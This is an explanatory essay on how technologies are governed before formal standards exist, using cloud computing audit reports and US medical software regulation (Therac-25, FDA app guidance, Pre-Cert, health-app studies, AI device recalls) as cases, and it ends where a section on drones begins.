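# What governs a technology before its standards exist: medical software, commercial drones, cloud computing and AI agents

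## What is left to govern a technology when it has no standards?

A new technology usually reaches paying customers before any standards body has agreed how makers should build it and before any legislature or agency has written a rule for it. Its interim period is the time between its first commercial use and the first formal standard or binding rule written for it. During that period, older law still applies, and officials, customers, auditors and insurers improvise other restraints on makers and users. An interim instrument is anything that shapes conduct during the interim period, such as an agency's advice, a contract term or a clause in an insurance policy.

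Cloud computing, the renting of processing power and storage over the internet, did not yet have its own standards in 2010, when Kurt Jackson had to choose a provider for a Pitney Bowes division that sold online software to businesses and governments. Jackson was a managing director there. According to Network World's *Secrecy of cloud computing providers raises IT security risks*, Terremark's willingness to allow site visits and discuss its data centres and its physical and network security weighed heavily in his choice. Other providers disclosed less. Adam Swidler, a product marketing manager at Google, acknowledged that the company kept quiet about the location of its data centres because it thought disclosure was a security risk, and that what it would reveal even under a non-disclosure agreement did not satisfy everybody. Providers tended to offer an audit report instead, prepared under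 SAS 70, a set of US rules for auditors who report on service firms. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought such a report "makes auditors happy" but is close to meaningless for security.

The right to inspect the building is sensible to ask for, and buyers fall back on it when there is no agreed description of a secure cloud. An inspection tells them more about physical security than about the software that keeps customers' data separate. Jackson's position was common. In late 2009, Forrester's *Cloud Security Front And Center* reported that security and compliance staff all worried that providers showed them little and followed no common standards, leaving users to fend for themselves.

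### What a formal standard does

A formal standard is a published technical or process specification agreed through a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or ASTM International. Some standards specify the shape of a connector or the steps of a safety test. Others, which *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) calls management standards, set out how an organisation should run itself, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A single firm's product can also become a standard in the loose sense because it is so widely used, as Nvidia's CUDA software did for training AI models, but it is not a formal standard because no recognised body agreed it.

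A standard, which Jackson did not have, is useful because many people can rely on the same text. Engineers learn from it what to build and how to test the result. Buyers can cite its number in a contract instead of sending a questionnaire, and auditors can use it as a baseline. Mueller and Yoo add that a detailed specification also helps establish who was responsible for a harm. A court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care can ask whether it met the standard, although compliance is evidence of care and rarely conclusive proof. An insurer can ask the same question before offering a policy.

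Lawyers use "standard" to mean nearly the opposite of a technical standard. In law, a standard is open-ended, like reasonable care, and a judge decides what it requires after the event, whereas a rule is precise and known in advance. A technical standard is therefore much closer to a legal rule. Before a technology has technical standards, the open-ended legal kind is often all that is left to govern it.

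### Why standards come late

Part of the delay is procedural. ISO allows up to three years for an ordinary project and up to two for an accelerated one. Before a project starts, it must pass a three-month ballot. According to ISO's account of its voting, a simple majority of participating national members must accept the proposal and at least five must offer experts, to confirm that the market wants the standard. A draft at a late stage needs approval from two thirds of the participating members and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Demand is easier to show once products are on sale, so the procedure tends to make standards late, although committees sometimes write them in anticipation of a market.

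Standards are also hard to write early because there is little evidence to base them on. Amazon opened its Elastic Compute Cloud, which rents out virtual machines by the hour, in 2006. At the end of 2009, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was on the fifteenth version of a document that only defined cloud computing, and Peter Mell, who led its cloud security team, complained that the typical definition was vague enough to cover all of modern IT (*Security in the Ether*, MIT Technology Review, 2009). That same year, researchers from the University of California, San Diego and MIT rented machines on Amazon's service and, for a few dollars, placed hostile ones on the same physical servers as their intended victims 40 percent of the time. They stole nothing, and Amazon said it had since blocked the method. A committee drafting a standard in 2006 could hardly have written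 a requirement against an attack that nobody had yet carried out.

Commercial interests can also delay standards. Once a technology has commercial value, the choice between two designs makes one firm richer than another, and the firms' engineers sit on the committee. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) tested this on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core protocols, and linked a slowdown in its output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became a business. Simcoe compared standards with documents that went through the same publication process without standard status, which makes ordinary bureaucratic delay a less likely explanation. Frustration with the same body in the mid-1990s led Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers to leave and found a rival, the World Wide Web Consortium.

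Legislatures and agencies also lag behind new technology, a delay usually called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a fast-developing technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Explanations differ on how much of the delay is due to technology. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) lists three causes: new capabilities built by combining old ones, a public that quickly takes new tools for granted, and a government that has grown worse at adapting. Only the first is technical. If the government's declining ability to adapt causes much of the delay, slower technology would not by itself produce timely rules.

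Earlier rules would not necessarily be better. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society can change a technology's course most easily in its early years, when it cannot yet tell what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and firms have built around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than timing, and cites other formulations that emphasize uncertainty. On that view, society may lose the chance to steer a technology by waiting, without learning much more about it.

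Collingridge also proposed ways of living with the dilemma, which tend to get less attention than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling list several in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, including keeping more than one technical option open, making a system's performance less sensitive to error, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. The last applies to the interim period, because an agency can reissue its advice and a customer can renegotiate a contract far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. An interim instrument is therefore, at least in principle, a correctable way to act on poor information.

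### A missing standard and a missing rule

Discussions of "unregulated" technology often confuse the lack of a consensus standard with the lack of a binding rule. A consensus standard is an agreement among people who know the technology, and nobody has to follow it. A public authority can enforce a binding rule whether or not anyone agreed to it. A technology can have either without the other. The interim period ends when the first one arrives, so the other may still be missing for years afterwards.

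The European Union's AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, before there were formal standards spelling out how to meet them. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), describes the EU's Code of Practice for those models as a bridge until such standards exist. In the meantime, firms must comply but have to guess, or take from the code, what compliance looks like. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, is the reverse case. ISO and IEC published it in 2023 and auditors can check a firm against it, but in most places no law requires anyone to adopt it. Standards and laws support each other where a regulator accepts conformity with a standard as sufficient for meeting a legal duty. However, ICC notes that a reference to a standard explains a regulation and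 cannot extend it.

### What fills the gap

Some laws apply to a technology before it has any standards. Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In the classic American case, *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most of the trade did without radios too. Contract law enforces whatever a buyer and seller agreed. Consumer protection law forbids deceiving customers, whatever the product. Older sector statutes also cover new technology when it enters their field. In 2010, for example, cloud customers worried about EU data-privacy law, which made the location of data matter, and about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US statute on corporate financial reporting that predates the commercial cloud.

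Courts apply general law slowly, and mostly after the harm is done. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, a US appeals court judging conduct from six years earlier remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Given enough lawsuits, judges will build up something like a specification, but few makers or buyers can wait for that, so most turn to more specific instruments.

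Several of these are soft law, meaning rules or expectations that influence conduct but that courts cannot directly enforce. Guidance is an agency's published view of what existing law means and how the agency will apply it. It does not itself bind the public, but a firm that departs from it knows the agency's position. Industry codes are rules of conduct that firms, trade groups or professional bodies write for voluntary adoption. People have long disagreed about whether guidance and codes prepare the way for binding rules or delay them.

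Agencies can also loosen existing law. Enforcement discretion is an agency's decision not to enforce a legal requirement against a class of products that it could regulate. An exemption, or waiver, is narrower because it permits one applicant to depart from a rule, usually on stated conditions. The agency governs through those conditions, since an applicant who breaks them loses the permission.

Buyers and insurers govern through contracts. Procurement terms are the conditions a buyer, often a government, sets for what it will buy. Insurance conditions are what a policyholder must do or maintain to get or keep cover. Both are binding once signed, but they do not apply to a firm that does not want the sale or the policy.

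An attestation report is an independent auditor's opinion on whether a firm's stated controls exist and work. It differs from a certificate of compliance, which measures the firm against somebody else's specification. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Security* (2010) describes two forms of SAS 70 report. In a Type I report, the auditor confirmed that the provider had documented processes for its stated objectives. In a Type II report, the auditor also tested on site whether the controls worked. SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16* holds that the opinion still concerned only the existence of controls, not their substance. Gartner, however, said a Type II report gave a very high degree of assurance about the controls examined. The two views differ less than they appear to, because the provider decided which controls the auditor would examine and could get a favourable report on a short list of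 easy ones.

### Four tests of an interim instrument

The existence of an instrument is weak evidence that it had much effect. To judge whether one worked, it helps to ask whom it covered, what happened to those who ignored it, whether it addressed the real hazards, and whether something better replaced it or it became entrenched.

Coverage is easy to overrate because the best-served customers are the most visible. Scott Sanchez, a security manager at Unisys, claimed in Redmond Channel Partner's *Cloud Visibility* (2010) that Amazon shared security details only with perhaps its five or ten largest clients. Sanchez worked for a competitor, and the figure may be only a jibe. Still, it fits what the lawyer David Navetta told Network World, that providers commonly refused to alter a contract for a single customer but that large companies and government agencies could expect more concessions.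 Smaller customers sometimes got acceptable terms too. Lawyers at Merit Medical Systems, a manufacturer, sent the standard agreements back and forth with their providers until both sides were satisfied.

Often nothing happens to those who ignore a soft-law instrument. Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. That figure doesn't measure how many firms complied anyway. Where there is a penalty, it need not be legal. In stem cell research, the top journals require authors to show that they followed the field's agreed research standards, and scientists who want to publish there comply. Carnegie Council notes that courts and insurers can have a similar effect, when judges treat a well-established set of principles as the measure of care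 or insurers refuse to cover liability.

An instrument may not address the hazard even when everyone follows it. SAS 70 covered processes relevant to financial statements, but cloud vendors presented it as proof of security. Gartner's Jay Heiser wrote that a claim to be "SAS 70 certified" indicated "either ignorance or deception". Becky Sharpe, who ran a scholarship management firm in Nashville, looked for a data centre with a SAS 70 report because clients had asked for one. She thought their IT departments used it to tick off items on a list. Buyers could learn more from reading a report than from knowing that it existed. In *Domain 4* (2009), a Cloud Security Alliance discussion thread, a contributor described a provider's report, released only under a non-disclosure agreement, that identified several key control deficiencies.

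The last test of a stopgap is what came after it. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* explains that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded to complaints about SAS 70 with a new family of reports, including SOC 2, which covers security and privacy controls. Other stopgaps stay in place. Marchant recalls experts insisting, around 2006, that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. This is not a failure if the stopgap is a good one, but the Collingridge dilemma applies to governance instruments as well as to technologies, and firms that have built their compliance departments around a poor one will be slow to give it up.

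Three technologies with long interim periods can be compared on these tests. Software as a medical device is software that performs a medical function without being part of a physical device. In the United States, it first came under a statute written for physical devices. Commercial drones are small unmanned aircraft flown for business, and for some years American operators could fly them legally only with individual permission. Cloud computing grew into a large industry by relying on contracts and audit reports like the ones Jackson's contemporaries argued over. The same question is open at the end of 2026 for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools with limited human supervision.

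## What governed medical software before rules were written for it?

Medical software had a regulator long before it had its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical equipment, gets most of its power over devices from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Congress passed them after products such as the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, injured thousands of women. The law defines a device as an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or "similar or related article" intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, a list that does not mention software.

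The phrase "intended for use" in the legal definition of a medical device still allowed the definition to cover software. Under the FDA's regulations, evidence of intended use can come from a product's labelling and advertising, what the maker's representatives say, and the circumstances of sale. *Mobile Medical Applications* (2015), the FDA's guidance on phone apps, gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The same code could be a device, much like an ophthalmoscope, if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the maker offers it as a general light source.

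This test let a 1976 law cover products that nobody had imagined when Congress passed it. It also gives makers some influence over whether the law applies, since a cautious description of a product may keep it outside the law.

### Clearance by resemblance

The law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA. Class II devices need more specific controls, and Class III devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence from the maker. Congress first meant performance standards to govern Class II, but the FDA wrote almost none in fourteen years. In 1990 Congress replaced them with "special controls", a looser category that can include testing requirements, guidance and monitoring after sale.

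Most devices that need a review reach the market through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The maker picks a product already legally on sale, the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If they also work in the same way, that is enough. If they work differently, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker does not have to prove separately that patients do better. The predicate may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an older product, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an article on AI devices, warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next.

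A product with no predicate falls by default into Class III, the high-risk class, however harmless it is. This default suited software badly, since programs that only stored, transferred or displayed data from medical devices were formally in Class III until February 2011, when the FDA moved them straight to Class I. An alternative route, De Novo, lets the maker of a low- or moderate-risk product without a predicate ask the FDA to create a new device type for it. The maker must show safety and effectiveness directly, and the product can then serve as a predicate for other firms' products.

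### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited brought the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to the US market as the equivalent of its earlier accelerators. Those machines had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam from firing in an unsafe position. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection, and some of that software came from the earlier machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died.

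Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the main investigation in 1993, traced the accidents to more than one programming fault. An operator who chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds could leave the machine with a mixture of the two settings. It would then fire at the high current meant for X-rays without the metal target that belonged in the beam's path. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger this because they typed faster. In a separate fault, a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check.

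The older law did have some force. In 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and required a corrective plan. After several revisions, the plan included hardware protection independent of the software. But the agency acted after patients had been hurt, and it had no agreed standard for medical software to hold the company to. Leveson and Turner found little documentation and little testing of the software on its own, and no rule then in force specified how much of either was required.

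### A draft policy and a late standard

In 1989 the FDA prepared a general statement, known as the Draft Software Policy, on when a computer product was a medical device and how the agency meant to regulate it. The FDA never finalized it. Its most lasting idea was that the agency could leave software unregulated if there was room for "competent human intervention" before the program affected a patient. A program that advised a doctor might therefore avoid review, while one that controlled a radiation beam would not.

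The FDA withdrew the policy in 2005, after sixteen years. In *Mobile Medical Applications* (2011), the draft version of its app guidance, it wrote that medical software had become so varied that a single policy would be impractical. The later version states only that the draft policy had not adequately addressed all the issues. No general policy replaced it. The FDA classified particular kinds of software, such as laboratory information systems, one at a time, and treated a program that analysed data from a device as an accessory, which takes on the class of its "parent" device. A firm whose product matched an existing type knew roughly what to do. Others had to reason by analogy, a situation the law professor Nathan Cortez has described as guidance hardening into a weak default.

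The first international standard devoted to medical software, IEC 62304, appeared in 2006 and built on an American standard from 2001. It describes how a maker should plan software, write its requirements, design, test, release and maintain it, and deal with reported problems. How much of this a maker must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could kill or seriously injure someone. The standard includes much of what Leveson and Turner had found missing at Atomic Energy of Canada.

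The standard ended the interim period on paper, but in practice it had little effect on people who did not know they were making a medical device. It is also a process standard, so a developer could follow every step and still implement a clinically wrong formula. Because the FDA recognises it, makers can cite conformity when applying for clearance, but this matters only to makers who apply.

Regulators also lacked a common vocabulary. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities including the FDA, published a definition of software as a medical device in 2013. In 2014 it added a grid that ranks such software from category I, the lowest, to category IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the medical decision depends on the software.

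| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A program that reads brain scans to decide treatment for an acute stroke is in category IV. The grid had no legal force, and American law kept using the three classes from 1976.

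### Three groups of apps

Smartphones made a manageable problem much larger, because anyone could now publish medical software worldwide from home. The FDA issued draft guidance on mobile medical apps in July 2011, the final version in September 2013 and an update in February 2015.

The guidance divides apps into three groups. Some are not devices, and the FDA does not regulate them. The draft listed electronic textbooks, flash cards for medical students, calorie counters and programs for billing or appointments. Other apps may meet the legal definition of a device but pose little risk, and the agency announced enforcement discretion for them. The rest, which it called mobile medical apps, are devices that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended. They must either serve as an accessory to a regulated device or turn the phone into one, as an app that interprets heart tracings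 does. The FDA expected most apps on the market to fall outside this last group.

The guidance had clear strengths as an interim measure. It explained to thousands of small developers, in plain language and with examples, whether the agency intended to regulate their apps. The agency could also revise it easily, and kept adding examples to its website after 2013 before moving them into the document in 2015. But it was only guidance, and its text defines "should" as a recommendation. An app under enforcement discretion was still legally a device, and the agency could later decide to enforce the requirements.

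The scope of the guidance probably mattered more than its legal status. The FDA counted app store owners as distributors, not manufacturers, so the guidance placed no duty on Apple or Google to check whether a medical app had clearance. Nearly every app passed through one of those two firms, and without their checks the FDA would have had to find non-compliant developers one by one.

### Advice to doctors

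The 2011 draft left clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians decide what to do, for separate guidance. Before that guidance appeared, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative programs, wellness apps and many electronic health records. The act wrote into statute much of what the FDA had been doing by discretion.

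The Act also excluded decision-support software that met four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. It must work with medical information, either about a patient or from other sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. This last condition resembles the "competent human intervention" of 1989.

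The FDA again interpreted these conditions through guidance, publishing a strict reading in September 2022 after two drafts. A program that gave a specific diagnosis, a risk score for a particular disease or advice on an urgent decision generally did not qualify for the exclusion, which made it doubtful that tools that warn hospital staff of sepsis would qualify. In January 2026 the agency replaced that version with a more permissive one. It will not enforce the requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Congress had not changed the statute in between, but hospitals and start-ups that had invested based on the 2022 reading had to adjust to the new one.

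### Judging the firm instead of the product

In July 2017, the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert, short for precertification. Software makers may release updates every week, so a law that requires products to be reviewed one at a time suits them poorly. The agency used the pilot to explore whether it could assess the firm instead. A firm that showed good engineering and a strong record on quality would get a lighter review of each product, and in return it would monitor how its software performed after release.

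Nine firms took part in the FDA's precertification pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The agency's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes the small number to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or organizations. With nine participants, the FDA did not need approval.

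The central tool was the Excellence Appraisal, a review of how a firm designs, tests and maintains its software. The FDA tested it in two ways. First, its reviewers went back to applications the agency had already decided and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of an appraisal. They could work with either a bare statement that the firm was precertified or a full report, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered. Second, volunteers with new products went through an ordinary De Novo review while the agency assembled a "mock" package from the appraisal and a streamlined review, to see whether it would have supported the same decision. The mock package did not affect the actual decision.

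The De Novo route severely limited this second test, because the FDA could neither try the approach on a broad sample nor keep its results within the pilot. The agency confined formal use of the new approach to De Novo because it writes special controls when it creates a device type, and it could include Pre-Cert conditions in them. However, few products are novel enough for De Novo, and the nine participating firms produced very few candidates. The conditions would also have applied to the device type, not the firm, so any later maker claiming equivalence to a participant's product would have had to meet controls designed for the pilot, even if the FDA had never appraised that maker.

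The FDA also had practical problems. It could not make participants provide anything the statute did not already require. Participants volunteered a good deal of information, but in forms too different to compare easily. The agency collected 250 performance indicators and metrics, on matters such as complaints, defects and rollbacks to an earlier version, and sorted them into nine categories. It had set no criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were not specific enough to support a regulatory decision.

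In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a new one would need legislation. The agency also found a problem that legislation would not solve. Appraising a firm could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and the agency could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal alone would be enough. A well-run firm can still produce a diagnostic program that misses disease. The pilot supports using evidence about a firm to shorten the review of its products, which is much less than the original idea. The SAS 70 reports on cloud providers had a similar limit.

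### What the apps did

While the FDA was refining its categories, patients were downloading apps that told them how much insulin to inject. The usual calculation adds a meal dose and a correction dose. The meal dose is the grams of carbohydrate in the meal divided by the grams that one unit of insulin covers. The correction dose is the difference between current and target blood glucose, divided by the fall that one unit produces. Someone about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, for whom one unit covers 10 grams, needs 6 units for the meal. If their glucose is 10 millimoles per litre, their target is 6 and one unit lowers glucose by 2, they need 2 more units, for a total of 8. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low.

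Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tried to test every such app in English. They searched the UK Apple and Android stores in August 2013 and found 46. Two reviewers independently tested each app with missing and extreme values and, where they could establish its formula, checked its answers against a set of test cases.

Only one of the 46 apps had no faults by the researchers' criteria. Forty-two (91 percent) failed to check fully that the numbers a user typed were plausible, and 27 would calculate a dose with one or more values missing. Thirty-one (67 percent) risked giving an inappropriate recommendation even when the user had entered everything correctly. Thirteen treated a missing glucose reading as zero, which would take 3 units off the meal dose in the example above. Six did not reduce the meal dose when glucose was already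 below target, a more dangerous error because it gives the user too much insulin.

Neither price nor platform was a reliable guide for patients choosing an app. Paid apps had output faults about as often as free ones (68 and 67 percent). Faults were less common in apps for Apple devices than in Android apps (56 and 81 percent), but with so few apps the difference could be due to chance, and Apple's review before release had clearly not caught the problem. Many developers who answered questions described their app as a personal project, often for a relative with diabetes, and the researchers found no sign of bad faith. IEC 62304 and a guidance document from Washington were unlikely to reach such developers.

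The study also provides some evidence on the guidance itself. Four of the apps stated that they were not for treatment or other medical use, but Huckvale and colleagues included them because, like medical regulators, they reasoned that a dose calculator has no other use. They judged that such calculators almost certainly met the definition of a medical device in both the United States and Europe. None of the 46 appeared to have completed the minimum regulatory steps, such as registration. In October 2014, a year after the FDA's final guidance, 41 were still on sale and only one known fault had disappeared. The sample came from UK stores, so it is not a clean test of American policy. The researchers also had no evidence of injuries, and nobody was collecting such evidence systematically. Android users alone had downloaded the calculators at least 105,000 times.

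### Seals of approval

Another body might be able to check the apps that regulators could not. In March 2013, the National Health Service (NHS) in England opened a Health Apps Library, which listed apps it had reviewed for clinical safety and compliance with data protection law. It seemed that clinicians could recommend these apps to patients with some confidence.

Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, examined 79 of the 88 apps that were in the library in July 2013. Over six months they used each app with invented patient details and intercepted everything it sent over the network, including encrypted traffic. They also copied the files it left on the phone and compared its behaviour with its privacy policy. No app encrypted the personal information it stored on the phone. Thirty-five sent identifying information, and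 23 of those sent it without encryption. Four sent both health and identifying details unprotected. Two had flaws in their online services that let an outsider retrieve other users' data. A third of the apps had no privacy policy.

The accreditation method seems to have been the cause. The library required developers to declare what data their app transmitted and to show that they had registered with the UK's data protection regulator, but it relied substantially on those declarations. Huckvale and colleagues found little deliberate deception, and no app transmitted information that its policy had expressly promised to withhold. Most developers had not described what their apps sent, so a check of their paperwork could not reveal it. The researchers gave the library details of the vulnerabilities in November 2014, and the NHS closed the library in October 2015.

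A private scheme in New York did test apps, but it failed faster. On 2 December 2013 Happtique (2013), a company owned by a hospital association's commercial arm, announced the first 19 apps to pass its certification programme. Intertek, a large testing firm, had checked privacy, security and operability, and clinical experts had reviewed the content. Harold Smith III, who ran a small health software company, then picked two of the certified apps at random and tested them. Dolan's *Happtique suspends mobile health app certification program* reports that both stored sensitive information as plain text and one did not use HTTPS, the standard way to encrypt web traffic. Telecare Aware's *Happtique halts app certification on data security concerns* identifies the apps as a diabetes tracker from MyNetDiary and TactioHealth5, and adds that the unencrypted data included user names and passwords.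 Smith published his findings on his blog, and Happtique suspended the programme the same month.

Two apps out of 19 is a tiny sample, but Smith chose them at random and both failed on basics, so the tests either did not cover these faults or covered them poorly. The episode also shows that public criticism could act as a sanction, since a certifier depends on its credibility and one blogger destroyed Happtique's in a few days. The NHS library had no such outside check for its first year and a half. In *‘Trust but verify’*, a commentary on the two app studies, Wicks and Chiauzzi (2015) add that any such scheme struggles to keep up, because a review can take months or years while developers may update an app within weeks. They also note that most patients go to the ordinary app stores and never see an accredited list. They suggest that store owners require developers to publish documentation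 on their medical calculators, so that outsiders could test them with automated tools. This would have put the duty on the store owners, which the FDA had left out.

### Truth in advertising

Consumer protection law applied whether or not an app was a medical device. In February 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law in the United States, announced cases against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. National Law Review's *FTC Settles with Marketers of Two Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015) reports that users photographed a mole and the app rated its melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC charged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for their claims of accuracy and early detection. The settlements barred them from repeating such claims without such evidence.

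A false "low risk" result can delay treatment of a cancer that is curable when caught early. Wicks and Chiauzzi cite a test in which a dermatology app correctly flagged only 10 percent of proven melanomas. The penalties were small, with settlements for both apps coming to just over $20,000, according to Dolan's *FTC fines two melanoma risk detection apps, MelApp and Mole Detective*. Two marketers of Mole Detective refused to settle at first, and the FTC resolved its case against the last defendant in August, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Resolves Case Against "Melanoma Detective" App Marketer* (2015). The agency had brought a similar action over two acne apps in 2011.

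The commissioners disagreed about how far this power should go, and the vote on the MelApp case was 4–1. In a dissent quoted in Happi's *FTC Cracks Down on Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015), Commissioner Ohlhausen saw little reason to think consumers had taken the advertisements to promise a dermatologist's accuracy, and pointed out that the advertisements never presented the apps as a substitute for one. The disagreement was about what buyers had understood, because that determines how much evidence the seller needs in an advertising case. The FTC's law applies to the advertising claims and not to the software, so a marketer who made no claim about early detection could have kept selling the same program under that law.

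### Recalls of AI devices

More recent evidence covers AI-enabled devices that did go through the FDA. Almost all of them came through the 510(k) route, which does not require tests on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 of these devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty had been recalled, for a total of 182 recall events. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

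A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. The difference is in the same direction as in the earlier study, but its size is unsettled.

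Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because somebody has to notice a fault and report it. In the earlier study, companies listed on a stock exchange made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such firms to launch early. An equally simple explanation is that large firms sell more units to more hospitals, so more people have the chance to find a defect. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled only 2.1 percent of software-only products, compared with 12.1 percent of those combining software with hardware. Software alone may be safer, or makers may correct it with updates that nobody records as recalls, a possibility the earlier study lists among its limitations.

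### Generative AI

By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, more than three quarters of them in radiology. Most do one narrow job, such as marking a suspected fracture on an X-ray. Generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images on request, is much harder to compare with a predicate. In September 2026 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no device on the market was using it in a regulated way.

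On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which has even less legal weight than guidance. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, sets out no regulatory expectations, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. After Pre-Cert, the question of authority matters in practice. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that the paper's ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, but that some of its ideas for control after sale may need new powers.

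The paper contains a risk grid that resembles the international one of 2014. One axis has four levels of software activity: only informing the user, directing the user towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other measures how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies important gaps: the grid does not settle whether a given function is a device at all, and nobody can yet tell how its regions correspond to Classes I, II and III.

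To review devices before sale, the FDA is considering a competence test modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the device through benchmarks of safety, clinical proficiency and the ability to cope with varied conditions, then confirm its performance in realistic clinical use. The agency would assess the finished product, not the underlying general-purpose model, because prompts, guardrails and the user interface can all change how the same model performs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The model's developer could choose to file confidential information about it with the FDA, which several device makers could then rely on. Software that can plan and carry out several steps or use other tools would face additional competence tests, though the FDA accepts that some such systems may not be devices.

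The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of samples of real outputs. Pre-Cert included a similar trade. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered this trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The recall studies suggest some reason for reluctance. If many faults emerge in the first year, patients treated that year are exposed to them before they are found, so monitoring would have to find them quickly.

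Formal guidance may be some way off. According to Covington, the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, policy grew out of individual decisions. From 2020 the agency accepted "predetermined change control plans", which let a maker modify its software without a fresh review if it has described the changes in advance. Congress authorised them only later. Firms with a generative product will probably have to learn from one another's clearances in the same way. Comments on the newer discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

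## What governed commercial drones before the first general rule?

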